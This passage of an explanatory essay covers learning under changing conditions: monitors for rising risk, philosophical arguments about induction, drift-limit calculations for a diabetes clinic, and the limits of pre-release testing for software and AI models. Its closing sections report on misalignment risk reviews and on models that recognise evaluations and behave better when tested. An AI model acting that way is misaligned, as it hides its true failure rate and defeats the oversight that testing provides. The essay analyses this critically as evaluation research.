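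Hanneke finds the exact condition under which some learner can succeed. For any sequence of shrinking sets of inputs, if no input belongs to all of them, the long-run share of the data in those sets must shrink to zero. The condition fails if the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on. No number belongs to the set of all numbers from k upwards for every k, but whatever k is, all the inputs eventually fall into that set, so the long-run share stays at 1. The first n answers reveal nothing about the others, because the rule could assign any answer to each new number.

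Every stationary process meets the condition, and so do some processes whose frequencies never converge. For example, the inputs could alternate between two values in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The share of each value so far would keep swinging between less than a third and more than two thirds, but a learner that has seen both values would know the right answer for every later input.

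Hanneke also constructs a single learner that succeeds on every process for which success is possible. After training, it continues to receive new inputs, but not their answers. It chooses from a growing list of candidate rules, and two rules that agree on the training data may differ on much of what comes later. To avoid choosing between such rules, the learner checks how often each pair disagrees on the new inputs. It uses as much of the list as it can without including a pair that disagrees much more often on the new inputs than on the training data, then picks the candidate from that part of the list that best fits the known answers.

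This result depends on the new inputs. If the possible inputs form a continuum, no single learner that stops changing after training succeeds on every process where some such learner could. The common method of predicting the answer of the nearest known example works whenever examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but it fails on a process that Hanneke constructs.

Hanneke calls the reasoning behind this approach an "optimist's decision theory". Anyone who tries to learn is assuming that learning is possible, so it makes sense to use a method that needs no other assumption. If it fails, no other method could have guaranteed success. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way.

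### No test for whether learning is possible

A consistent test of Hanneke's condition would answer "possible" or "impossible" after each input, with an error probability that approaches zero as data accumulate. Hanneke proves that no such test exists if there are infinitely many possible inputs. For any given test, the proof constructs a sequence of inputs on which the error probability does not approach zero.

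The sequence starts by repeating one input. If it did so forever, learning would be possible. Once the test outputs "possible" with probability above one half, the sequence switches to inputs it has never used before, a new one each time. If that continued forever, learning would be impossible. Once the test outputs "impossible" with probability above one half, the sequence returns to repeating the original input.

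The test isn't consistent, whether or not it always reacts eventually. If it does, the sequence keeps switching and the test's answers never settle. If it fails to react at some stage, the sequence stays in that stage forever, and the test has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at every later time.

The same proof applies to learners that are given the right answer after each prediction. Hanneke concludes that the possibility of learning "truly is an assumption, rather than a testable hypothesis".

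The theorem is about tests that would have to work for every process, and about a property that depends on the infinite future. It doesn't prevent a clinic from testing a narrower claim about the days it has already observed.

### What a record can refute

Suppose the clinic assumes a drift rate of at most 0.0001 per day. Average performance in two consecutive periods of 500 days can then differ by at most 0.05. If the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 between the periods, that is 0.10 more than the assumed drift could cause. If the days are independent, an excess this large would occur by chance with probability at most 0.7%, by Hoeffding's inequality, so the clinic should reject its assumption.

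A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data are plausible under an assumption. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm includes a similar test. They prove that if the algorithm stops because two averages differ too much, the distribution has changed by more than the sampling error, except with the small probability of failure that the user allows. Analysts can also test a fitted trend by looking for patterns in its errors. If the scores are above the fitted line for 100 days and below it for the next 100, the line is probably wrong.

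Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. If both 500-day averages are 0.80, performance may have been constant, or it may have risen and fallen by much more than 0.0001 a day within each period. Since patients A and B have the same record, any test of that record passes equally often for both.

Repeating an ordinary test also raises the risk of error, as it did with SPIN's safety tests. A clinic that applies a 5% test every day as scores accumulate will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. Continuous monitoring needs a test that accounts for repeated testing.

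### A monitor that bets

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a betting game like the one for routing queries between language models, but here the imaginary fund grows when the system does badly. Suppose the clinic accepts hypoglycaemia on at most 5% of days. Let zₜ be 1 on a day with hypoglycaemia and 0 otherwise, and let ε = 0.05 be the limit. The monitor works as follows:

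1. It starts with a fund of 1.
2. Before each day, it chooses a bet size λ using only earlier results.
3. After the day, it multiplies the fund by 1 + λ(zₜ − ε).
4. It raises an alarm if the fund reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

With λ = 3, a bad day multiplies the fund by 3.85 and a good day by 0.85. If 5% of days are bad, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3.85 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 1, so the fund isn't expected to grow. A fund that can't go below zero and isn't expected to grow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So with δ = 0.05, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

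This guarantee requires no assumption about how the environment changes. The risk can vary in any way, as long as it stays at or below 5% each day given what happened before, and the days don't have to be independent. Timans and colleagues require only that the loss lies within fixed limits and that the monitor receives the result of each decision.

However, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. Timans and colleagues bound the time to detection only under further conditions. Without those conditions, the delay has no limit, because the risk might stay just above 5% or exceed it only occasionally.

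If the risk jumps to a new level and stays there, we can calculate the typical delay. The table assumes independent days, a false-alarm limit of 5%, a fund of 1 at the time of the change, and the best bet size for each new risk.

| Share of bad days after the change | Days until the alarm | Extra bad days by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 21 | 3 |
| 10% | 145 | 7 |
| 6% | 3,020 | 30 |

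No monitor with the same false-alarm limit can be faster on average, because each day provides only limited evidence. The smallest increase takes about eight years to detect and causes the most extra bad days before the alarm.

In practice the new risk is unknown, so the monitor may use a poor value of λ. With λ = 3, the fund tends to shrink even when 10% of days are bad, which is twice the limit. The monitor can adjust λ as results come in, but finding a good value takes time.

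### Starting a new bet every day

A long safe period also delays the alarm. If the clinic bets with λ = 3 for 100 days while 5% of days are bad, the fund typically falls to about 1/6,000 of its starting value. If the risk then jumps to 20%, the monitor needs about 84 days to raise an alarm, compared with 21 if the fund were still at its starting value, because the fund first has to recover its losses.

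*E-detectors* avoid this by opening a new fund of 1 every day and adding all the funds together. If Mₜ is the total after day t, then

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(zₜ − ε))

There is always a fresh fund when the change occurs, however bad the earlier bets were. But the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. If the alarm level is 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α days. With an alarm level of 1,000, that average is at least 1,000 days, and detecting a jump to 20% takes about 50 days.

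*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to text and images, where it is hard to say in advance what might change. At each step, the monitor uses past data to form a hypothesis about how the new data differ from the old, for example that images have become blurrier. It then checks whether the next image is blurrier than the average in a calibration set from before the change. The monitor can revise the hypothesis at any time, as long as it does so before the next image arrives and without using the calibration set.

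They tested this on three real datasets, including data from an AI scribe, software that writes up medical consultations. Monitors that updated their estimates detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. The theorem on false alarms applies only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The theorem also assumes that observations are independent and that nothing changes before the single change the monitor is meant to detect.

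Some monitors are slow to detect a rise in risk because they average over the whole time since deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an earlier rule by Podkopaev and Ramdas that raises an alarm when the average risk since deployment is clearly above the original risk plus a tolerance. Suppose the original risk is 5%, the tolerance is two percentage points, and the risk stays at 5% for 1,000 days before jumping to 20%. Even with no sampling error, the average takes another 154 days to rise above 7%.

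### Harm before the alarm

Whether these delays are acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. Three extra days of mild hypoglycaemia may be acceptable before a doctor discovers that the patient's body has changed, because the doctor can then lower the dose and the patient recovers. Similarly, a robot's owner can replace worn motors after a few weeks of lower earnings.

But if a single bad day can be fatal, a monitor that counts deaths can't raise an alarm until someone has died. The clinic could monitor warning signs instead, such as slightly low glucose readings. This works only if the warning signs come early enough and still precede serious harm after the environment changes.

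Results can also arrive late. If a system makes 1,000 diagnoses a day and doctors need 30 days to confirm each one, the monitor receives no results from the new conditions until 30 days after a change. By then the system has made 30,000 more diagnoses. The monitor may raise an alarm within minutes of receiving results, but most of the harm has already happened.

An alarm is also useful only if it leads to a better outcome. Patient B's score falls to 0 on day 1,001. If the clinic requires an average score of at least 0.75, a monitor with a fresh fund and λ = 2 multiplies the fund by 2.5 each day the score is 0, so it raises the alarm after four days. The alarm doesn't help patient B, who scores 0 on any settings.

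Even when a better action exists, the environment has to stay the same long enough for a learner to find it. In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, Peng (2026) studies a network of agents that must agree on one action. The method ignores local changes that cancel out across the network and switches only when fresh data show that a different action has become best for the network as a whole. Each change in the network's best action reduces the network's performance by an amount proportional to the time it takes to notice the change, confirm it and tell every agent. Peng's guarantee requires the best action to stay the same for longer than this takes. If it changes more often, the agents may switch to an action that is already out of date.

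## What can justify the assumption if data cannot?

A clinic's record can show that a patient changed too fast in the past, but not that the patient will change slowly in future, so a clinic that relies on a drift limit needs another reason to believe in it. Philosophers have looked for such reasons since the 18th century, when David Hume asked why anyone expects the next piece of bread to nourish them just because earlier pieces did.

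### Hume's argument

The argument in Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) has roughly these steps:

1. To infer anything about the future from past experience, we have to suppose that the future will resemble the past.
2. An argument for this supposition must use either pure logic or experience.
3. Logic can't establish it, because "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". We can easily imagine trees that flourish in December and decay in June.
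4. Experience can't establish it either, because every argument from experience already supposes that the future will resemble the past. The argument would be circular.
5. So we have no argument for the supposition.

The case of patients A and B, who have the same record and opposite futures, is a version of step 3. Step 4 applies to any attempt to check a drift limit. Suppose ten years of records show that no patient's performance moved by more than 0.0001 per day. To conclude that this will hold next year, the clinic has to assume that drift limits persist. It could check whether they persisted in earlier decades, but that too would be evidence only about the past. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that the same doubt applies to any procedure for deciding whether an assumption is adequate.

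Some philosophers accept a circular justification of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. They argue that induction has worked so far, so by induction it will continue to work. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reports the standard objection that the same kind of argument can be used to defend a much worse method. A forecaster who always expects past patterns to reverse has nearly always been wrong, so by the forecaster's own rule, the method should succeed from now on.

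Donald Williams and David Stove tried to justify the assumption without appealing to experience. They argued from the mathematical fact that most large samples closely resemble the population they come from, so we may expect our own sample to do so too. Henderson explains that even defenders of this argument don't apply it when there is reason to think the sampling favours some cases over others. The clinic has such a reason, because every day in its sample comes before the days it wants to predict. In a random sample of days 1 to 2,000, about half the days would fall after patient B's collapse, and the clinic would notice the collapse at once.

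Hume also concluded, as in the argument about arbitrary change, that the record alone can't support a forecast. He added that if there is any suspicion that the past may be no rule for the future, "all experience becomes useless", which is too strong if the suspected change is limited. For example, with a drift rate of 0.0001 per day, past scores still determine today's performance to within about 0.09.

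How much uniformity we must assume depends on the guarantee we want. A forecaster who gets feedback after each day can produce intervals that are right about 90% of the time over 10,000 days without assuming any limit on change. Forecasting tomorrow's expected score requires a limit on how much can change in one day. Forecasting a year ahead with the same margin for future drift requires a daily limit 365 times stricter, unless some pattern is known to persist.

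Hume thought that habit, rather than reasoning, makes people expect the future to be like the past, though he didn't advise anyone to stop learning from experience. Habit may explain why doctors trust a familiar treatment, but the clinic can't use it to estimate the drift.

### Grue emeralds and steady scores

The claim that the future resembles the past is too vague as it stands, because the future always resembles the past in some respects and differs in others. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Those birthdays are no reason to expect the person to be under 40 on the next one.

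In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one observed after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Both predictions extend a pattern that has held for every emerald observed so far.

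The clinic can define a grue-like "flipped score" that equals the ordinary score through day 1,000 and 1 minus the ordinary score afterwards. If the ordinary score stays at 0.80, the patient is fine on day 1,001, but if the flipped score stays at 0.80, the ordinary score drops to 0.20. The two scores are identical throughout the record, so any test of whether one has been steady gives the same result for the other.

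The flipped score seems artificial to us because we need a date to define it in terms of the ordinary score. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with flipped scores would need a date to define the ordinary score. His solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, which again treats past success as a guide to the future.

Nobody would seriously propose a flipped score, but the same difficulty arises with quantities that doctors really use. Suppose a patient's glucose is 240 mg/dL and the target is 120. Two years ago, one unit of insulin lowered this patient's glucose by 30, so the right correction was 4 units. One year ago, a unit lowered it by only 20, so the right correction was 6 units. The clinic assumes that the trend will continue in a straight line:

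| | Two years ago | One year ago | Now, if sensitivity follows a line | Now, if the dose follows a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in glucose per unit (mg/dL) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Correct dose (units) | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

If the right dose is 8 units and the clinic gives 12, glucose falls by 180 mg/dL to 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. "The trend continues" therefore becomes an assumption only when the clinic specifies which quantity follows the trend. A third measurement could rule out one of these two lines, but other curves would still fit all three points. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* draws the same lesson from Goodman, that induction can't justify our choice of the ways the future will resemble the past, because we make that choice before we use induction.

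### A method that succeeds if any method does

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification. He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. If induction is the only method that can work, we have a reason to use it even if we don't know that it will work.

Reichenbach applied this to the straight rule, which uses the frequency observed so far as an estimate of the long-run frequency. If 950 of the first 1,000 days were good, the estimate is 95%. If the frequency of good days settles down to some limit, the straight rule eventually gets as close to that limit as we like, and otherwise there is no limit for any method to find.

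This gives the clinic almost no guidance for a particular day. Henderson notes that infinitely many other rules also reach the correct limit. One such rule could estimate the share of good days at 99% for the first 10,000 days, whatever happens, and only then switch to the observed frequency. It has the same long-run justification as the straight rule, even though a clinic following it would judge every treatment safe for 27 years. Hanneke's learner, which succeeds whenever learning is possible, also has no guarantee for a given date.

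Reichenbach also compared us to someone fishing in unexplored waters, who should cast the net because they will certainly catch no fish otherwise. Henderson reports Marc Lange's objection that this assumes we lose nothing by trying. A clinic that tries a new policy can harm the patient, and it could keep the doctor's settings instead.

A method can also succeed when frequencies never settle. If good and bad days come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the last, the share of good days never settles, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every day. Reichenbach replied that we could use induction to recognize that such a method works and to justify relying on it. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, finds that the straight rule can't both predict events and evaluate methods in the way this reply needs.

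Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no single computer program can predict well in every case where some program can. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Solomonoff induction*. For any program that states each day the probability that a patient's next day will be good, we can construct a patient whose next day always turns out in a way the program gave a probability of at most 50%. The program never does better than a coin toss on this patient. But a second program can run the first, work out the patient's whole future, and predict every day correctly.

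### No free lunch

Putnam's result resembles the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* illustrates them with a person who tries to predict each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule makes no errors in one of these histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

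The uniform weighting is itself a strong assumption, but the paper also gives a weaker result that needs no weighting. For every algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

The paper responds that most real learning algorithms take a model as input as well as data. The model contains the user's assumptions, and we can ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the data given that model. For example, cross-validation picks the candidate that best predicts data held back from training. Theorems show that, under suitable assumptions, this is better than picking the candidate that predicts the held-back data worst.

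A drift limit is an input of this kind. Given Δ, the clinic can prove that averaging a certain number of days works nearly as well as any method could. The proof assumes the value of Δ and doesn't justify it.

### Following the best record

Gerhard Schurz returned to Reichenbach's idea but compared methods only with a given list of rivals. His "meta-induction" combines the rivals' forecasts and gives more weight to those with better records, as Hedge does. Its regret per forecast approaches zero on every possible sequence of events, so in the long run it does about as well as the best method on the list. This guarantee is a theorem, so it doesn't rely on induction.

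Schurz then observes that scientific methods have so far predicted far better than horoscopes and other rivals, so meta-induction now favours science. If we have good reason to follow meta-induction, we seem to have good reason to follow science too.

Sterkenburg (2019) concludes, with qualifications, that the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction. One qualification is that science must have been much more successful than its rivals, because having the largest weight in the combined forecast isn't enough. Suppose the scientific forecast is 0.80 with a weight of 40%, and a dozen rivals that forecast 0.20 share the other 60%. The combined forecast is 0.44, so following it wouldn't mean following science.

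The argument also justifies using scientific methods only for now. If they start to fail, meta-induction will switch to something else. That is reasonable for someone who can revise the forecast every day, but a clinic that must decide today about day 1,100 won't yet have the results that would trigger the switch. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) extends the method to justify general claims as well as next-step predictions. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson, 2023) questions whether a justification for meta-induction carries over to ordinary induction.

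Sterkenburg argues in a companion paper that the method must also cope with a list of rivals that grows as people invent new methods. The list can also include grue-like methods. Suppose one forecaster forecasts 0.80 every day, and another forecasts 0.80 through day 1,000 and 0.20 afterwards. Their records through day 1,000 are identical, so if they started with equal weights they still have equal weights, and the combined forecast for day 1,001 is 0.50, the same as guessing without data. Unequal starting weights would avoid this, but the clinic would have to justify them by something other than the two forecasters' records.

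Even without such a rival, small regret is consistent with a disaster on day 1,001.

### Local facts

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, John Norton argues that particular facts about a subject, not a general principle, justify the inferences within it. This would answer a question Norton quotes from John Stuart Mill, who asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion while countless instances sometimes aren't. Chemists can infer a metal's melting point from one pure sample because they know that samples of an element behave alike. But seeing thousands of animals move their lower jaw doesn't show that all animals do, and according to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, the crocodile was an exception.

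On this view, Hume's circle doesn't arise, because no universal rule needs to justify itself. But each local fact needs its own evidence. The clinic's belief that bodies change slowly relies on studies of other patients, which rely on facts about measurement and chemistry, and so on. Norton replies that mature sciences normally work this way. Their results support one another in a dense network, and scientists may adopt a hypothesis provisionally as long as they later find independent support for it.

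*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* expresses less confidence that this escapes scepticism, since replacing circular reasoning with an endless series of assumptions may still leave an assumption unsupported. Henderson quotes Samir Okasha's milder view: "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all".

For a safety promise about one particular day, Norton's view is more useful than Reichenbach's or Schurz's. If insulin sensitivity can't change by more than a certain amount overnight, that fact limits what can happen on day 1,001, not just the long-run average. The promise fails if the supposed fact is false. But people can investigate that fact using many patients and different kinds of experiment, whereas this patient's record can't distinguish between patients A and B. Norton recommends learning more facts to control the risk of an induction.

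### From a mechanism to a drift limit

To turn such facts into a number, the clinic needs to know how fast the mechanism can change and how strongly performance depends on it:

drift in performance per day ≤ (largest daily change in the mechanism) × (largest effect of each unit of change)

Suppose studies of many patients indicate that insulin sensitivity changes by at most 0.2% of its starting value per day, and simulations indicate that each 1% change lowers the policy's score by at most 0.002. The score can then fall by at most 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 per day. Both bounds matter because a slow change in the body can still change the score quickly if the policy is sensitive to it.

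A mechanism can also limit change that the system itself causes. In the earlier robot example, each run lowers all later earnings by 5%. If the robot can run at most once a day, wear leaves it with at least 59% of its earning power after ten days, whatever policy it follows.

But such a limit covers only the mechanism in question. Insulin sensitivity may change slowly with age but drop within a day during an infection, and an insulin pump can break. The clinic could allow for these events separately. If the chance that at least one occurs in the next 100 days is at most 2%, a 95% guarantee becomes a 93% guarantee. The 2% also needs evidence, such as how often similar patients have infections and pump failures, and it assumes that new kinds of events don't push the chance above 2%.

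### The largest drift a conclusion can tolerate

When nobody can agree on a drift limit, the clinic can instead calculate how much drift it would take to change its conclusion. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which varies an uncertain assumption to find out when the conclusion changes.

Suppose the clinic measures a performance of 0.80 today, with a sampling error of at most 0.04 at the 95% level. It wants performance to be at least 0.70 in 100 days. If performance can fall by Δ per day, the promise holds as long as

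0.80 − 0.04 − 100Δ ≥ 0.70

so Δ can be at most 0.06 / 100 = 0.0006 per day. The limit of 0.0004 from the insulin example is below this, so the clinic can go ahead, and its promise would hold for 150 days. If a doctor thinks that performance could fall by 0.001 per day, the clinic shouldn't make the promise for more than 60 days.

The table shows how the tolerable drift depends on the other numbers, with the threshold kept at 0.70.

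| Measured performance | Sampling error | Horizon (days) | Tolerable drift per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.0006 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.0008 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 100 | 0.0010 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.0060 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 1,000 | 0.00006 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.73 | 0.04 | 100 | none |

Even a perfect measurement would raise the tolerable drift only from 0.0006 to 0.001. Shortening the horizon to 10 days would raise it tenfold. In the last row, the promise fails even if nothing changes, because the lower bound on today's performance is already 0.69.

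The figure of 0.0006 is useful because the clinic can calculate it without assuming anything about the future. It is not an estimate of the actual drift, and it gives no probability that the actual drift is smaller. The disagreement is then about whether performance could fall faster than this figure, which a doctor may be able to answer from physiology.

The fall can also be sudden. The promise holds whenever performance on day 100 is no more than 0.06 below today's, so it still holds after a single drop of 0.05 but not after one of 0.07. When the new policy is compared with the doctor's settings, the tolerable drift is half as large, because one policy may get worse while the other gets better. If the new policy leads by 0.06 after allowing for sampling error, each policy's performance can change by at most 0.0003 per day.

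Goodman's point applies here too, because the result depends on which quantity drifts. The 0.0006 limit applies to the expected score for a whole day. In the insulin simulator, where small changes in each minute add up over the day, the same limit would require that no event's probability in any minute change by more than about 0.0000004 overnight.

The calculation also assumes that 0.80 is a measurement of today's performance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sampling error of 0.04 requires about 936 independent scores. If they all come from one patient at one per day, they are 467 days old on average, and performance may have drifted during that time too. The inequality then becomes

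0.80 − 0.04 − (100 + 467)Δ ≥ 0.70

and the tolerable drift is only about 0.0001 per day. That is below the limit of 0.0004 from the insulin example, so the clinic can't go ahead. With 936 scores from similar patients on a single day it could, but only if it has reason to believe that this patient responds as they do.

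## What does testing before release show about an AI system in use?

Developers can run thousands of tests in a day before releasing software, so conditions have no time to change during testing. But like a clinic that uses scores from similar patients, they have to assume similarity, in their case between what the system meets in the tests and what it will meet in use.

### Three divided by the number of tests

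Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of other uses. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ ln 20 / n, or about 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. The same rule gave the earlier limit of 0.3% a day on the chance of a crisis after 1,000 calm days.

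The rule holds only if the tests are random draws from the same distribution as real use. Suppose that a share u of real use is unlike anything in the tests. The tests place no limit on failures there, just as 1,000 days of scores placed none on day 1,001, so in the worst case every such use fails:

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

| Tests without a failure | Limit if use resembles testing | Limit if 1% of use is untested |
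|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

Beyond about 300 tests, the untested share adds more to the limit than the sampling error does. If a developer has run 10,000 tests without a failure, running another 990,000 of the same kind, also without a failure, lowers the limit only from 1.03% to 1.0003%.

A change in the mix of requests can also raise the failure rate, even if every kind of request appeared in the tests. If one kind made up only ten of the 10,000 tests (0.1%) and the system passed all ten, its failure rate on that kind could still be as high as 26%. If that kind grew to 10% of real use, it alone could add 2.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

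Developers can estimate the share of real use that the tests didn't cover by sampling requests. If 300 randomly chosen requests all resemble something in the tests, the untested share is below 1% with 95% confidence, again by the 3/n rule. But the estimate applies only to the period sampled, and it depends on someone's judgment of what counts as resembling a test.

### A million years of testing

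Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a requirement that a system fail with probability at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

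Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. In an experiment Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the logarithm of the failure rate kept falling in a straight line, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. All these figures assume that each version of the program has a constant failure rate. If the rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

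Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record is worth to someone with no other knowledge of the program. Using a prior that represents this ignorance, they find that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. It has a 95% chance of surviving another 53 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. To be confident after only 1,000 hours of testing that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing, someone must already have believed this before testing started.

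Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. A bridge engineer can test a beam with twice the expected load and infer that it will hold a normal load. Software testers can't make a similar inference, because software fails when particular events combine in ways nobody thought of, not when some measurable stress gets too high. For the same reason, it is hard to judge whether a new request resembles a tested one.

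Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, writing that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also write that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and deny having set a fixed number. Systems range from a nuclear shutdown system, which may consist of a few lines of code, to air traffic control, which is a huge network of interacting programs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability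 this way.

### Tests of current AI models

A widely used model answers so many queries that even rare failures happen often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a billion queries a day would produce 300,000 failures.

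The way people use a model also changes after release. Jones and colleagues expect people to try a model in new settings once they know what it can do, and attackers to adapt their queries to its answers. A company may connect the model to new tools. If the model only answered questions in the tests but can now send emails or run code, the same mistake has different consequences.

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tests produced no upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly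 on the trend across earlier models continuing, which is a regularity assumption. The assumption may be a good one, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The Risk Report argues that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One reason it gives is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for arguments like this. If a method has produced n products, all of them good, and we know nothing else, the next one is good with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good models in a row, that probability would be 90%. The formula also assumes that the new model belongs to the same population as the old ones,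 which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last. Anthropic also cites its training process and direct tests of the new models.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in an earlier report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and explicitly extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope lets people check whether a new model falls outside it.

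METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An assessment that would probably come out the same for a dangerous model has low statistical power, so a reassuring result from it is weak evidence. An argument from limited capability also doesn't carry over to more capable models.

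METR's first review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerns, and Anthropic had a newer Mythos model within days of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence even over a few months.

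An AI system can also be in use before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. By then, the developer's own staff may have used it for a long time, and some of the most serious risks could arise during that use. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo Research has an interest in recommending embedded evaluators because it tests AI models and has been taking steps towards working inside AI companies.

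### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may act differently in it than in use, even if both involve exactly the same kinds of requests.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails 1% of the time. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 1%. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, it will behave as it would in use in only about ten of 10,000 tests. There is about a 90% chance that it passes all ten, leaving no failures in the whole set. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, about a thirtieth of the true rate. If the model recognises only half the tests, we would expect 50 failures, and the testers would almost certainly notice. A model that recognises every test produces the same results as a safe one, so by the two-patient argument no number of such tests can tell them apart.

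Current models commonly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from the system card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated behaviour audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

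These percentages don't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema mainly criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. We also can't treat the other 57% of transcripts as an unbiased sample of normal behaviour, because the most dangerous situations may be the ones that look most like tests. The audit could therefore contain very few dangerous situations that the model took to be real. In the calculation above, such situations would belong to the untested share.

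Applying test results to a model in use requires assuming that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, which states how the model should behave. Ordinary tests can't show whether a given model complies.

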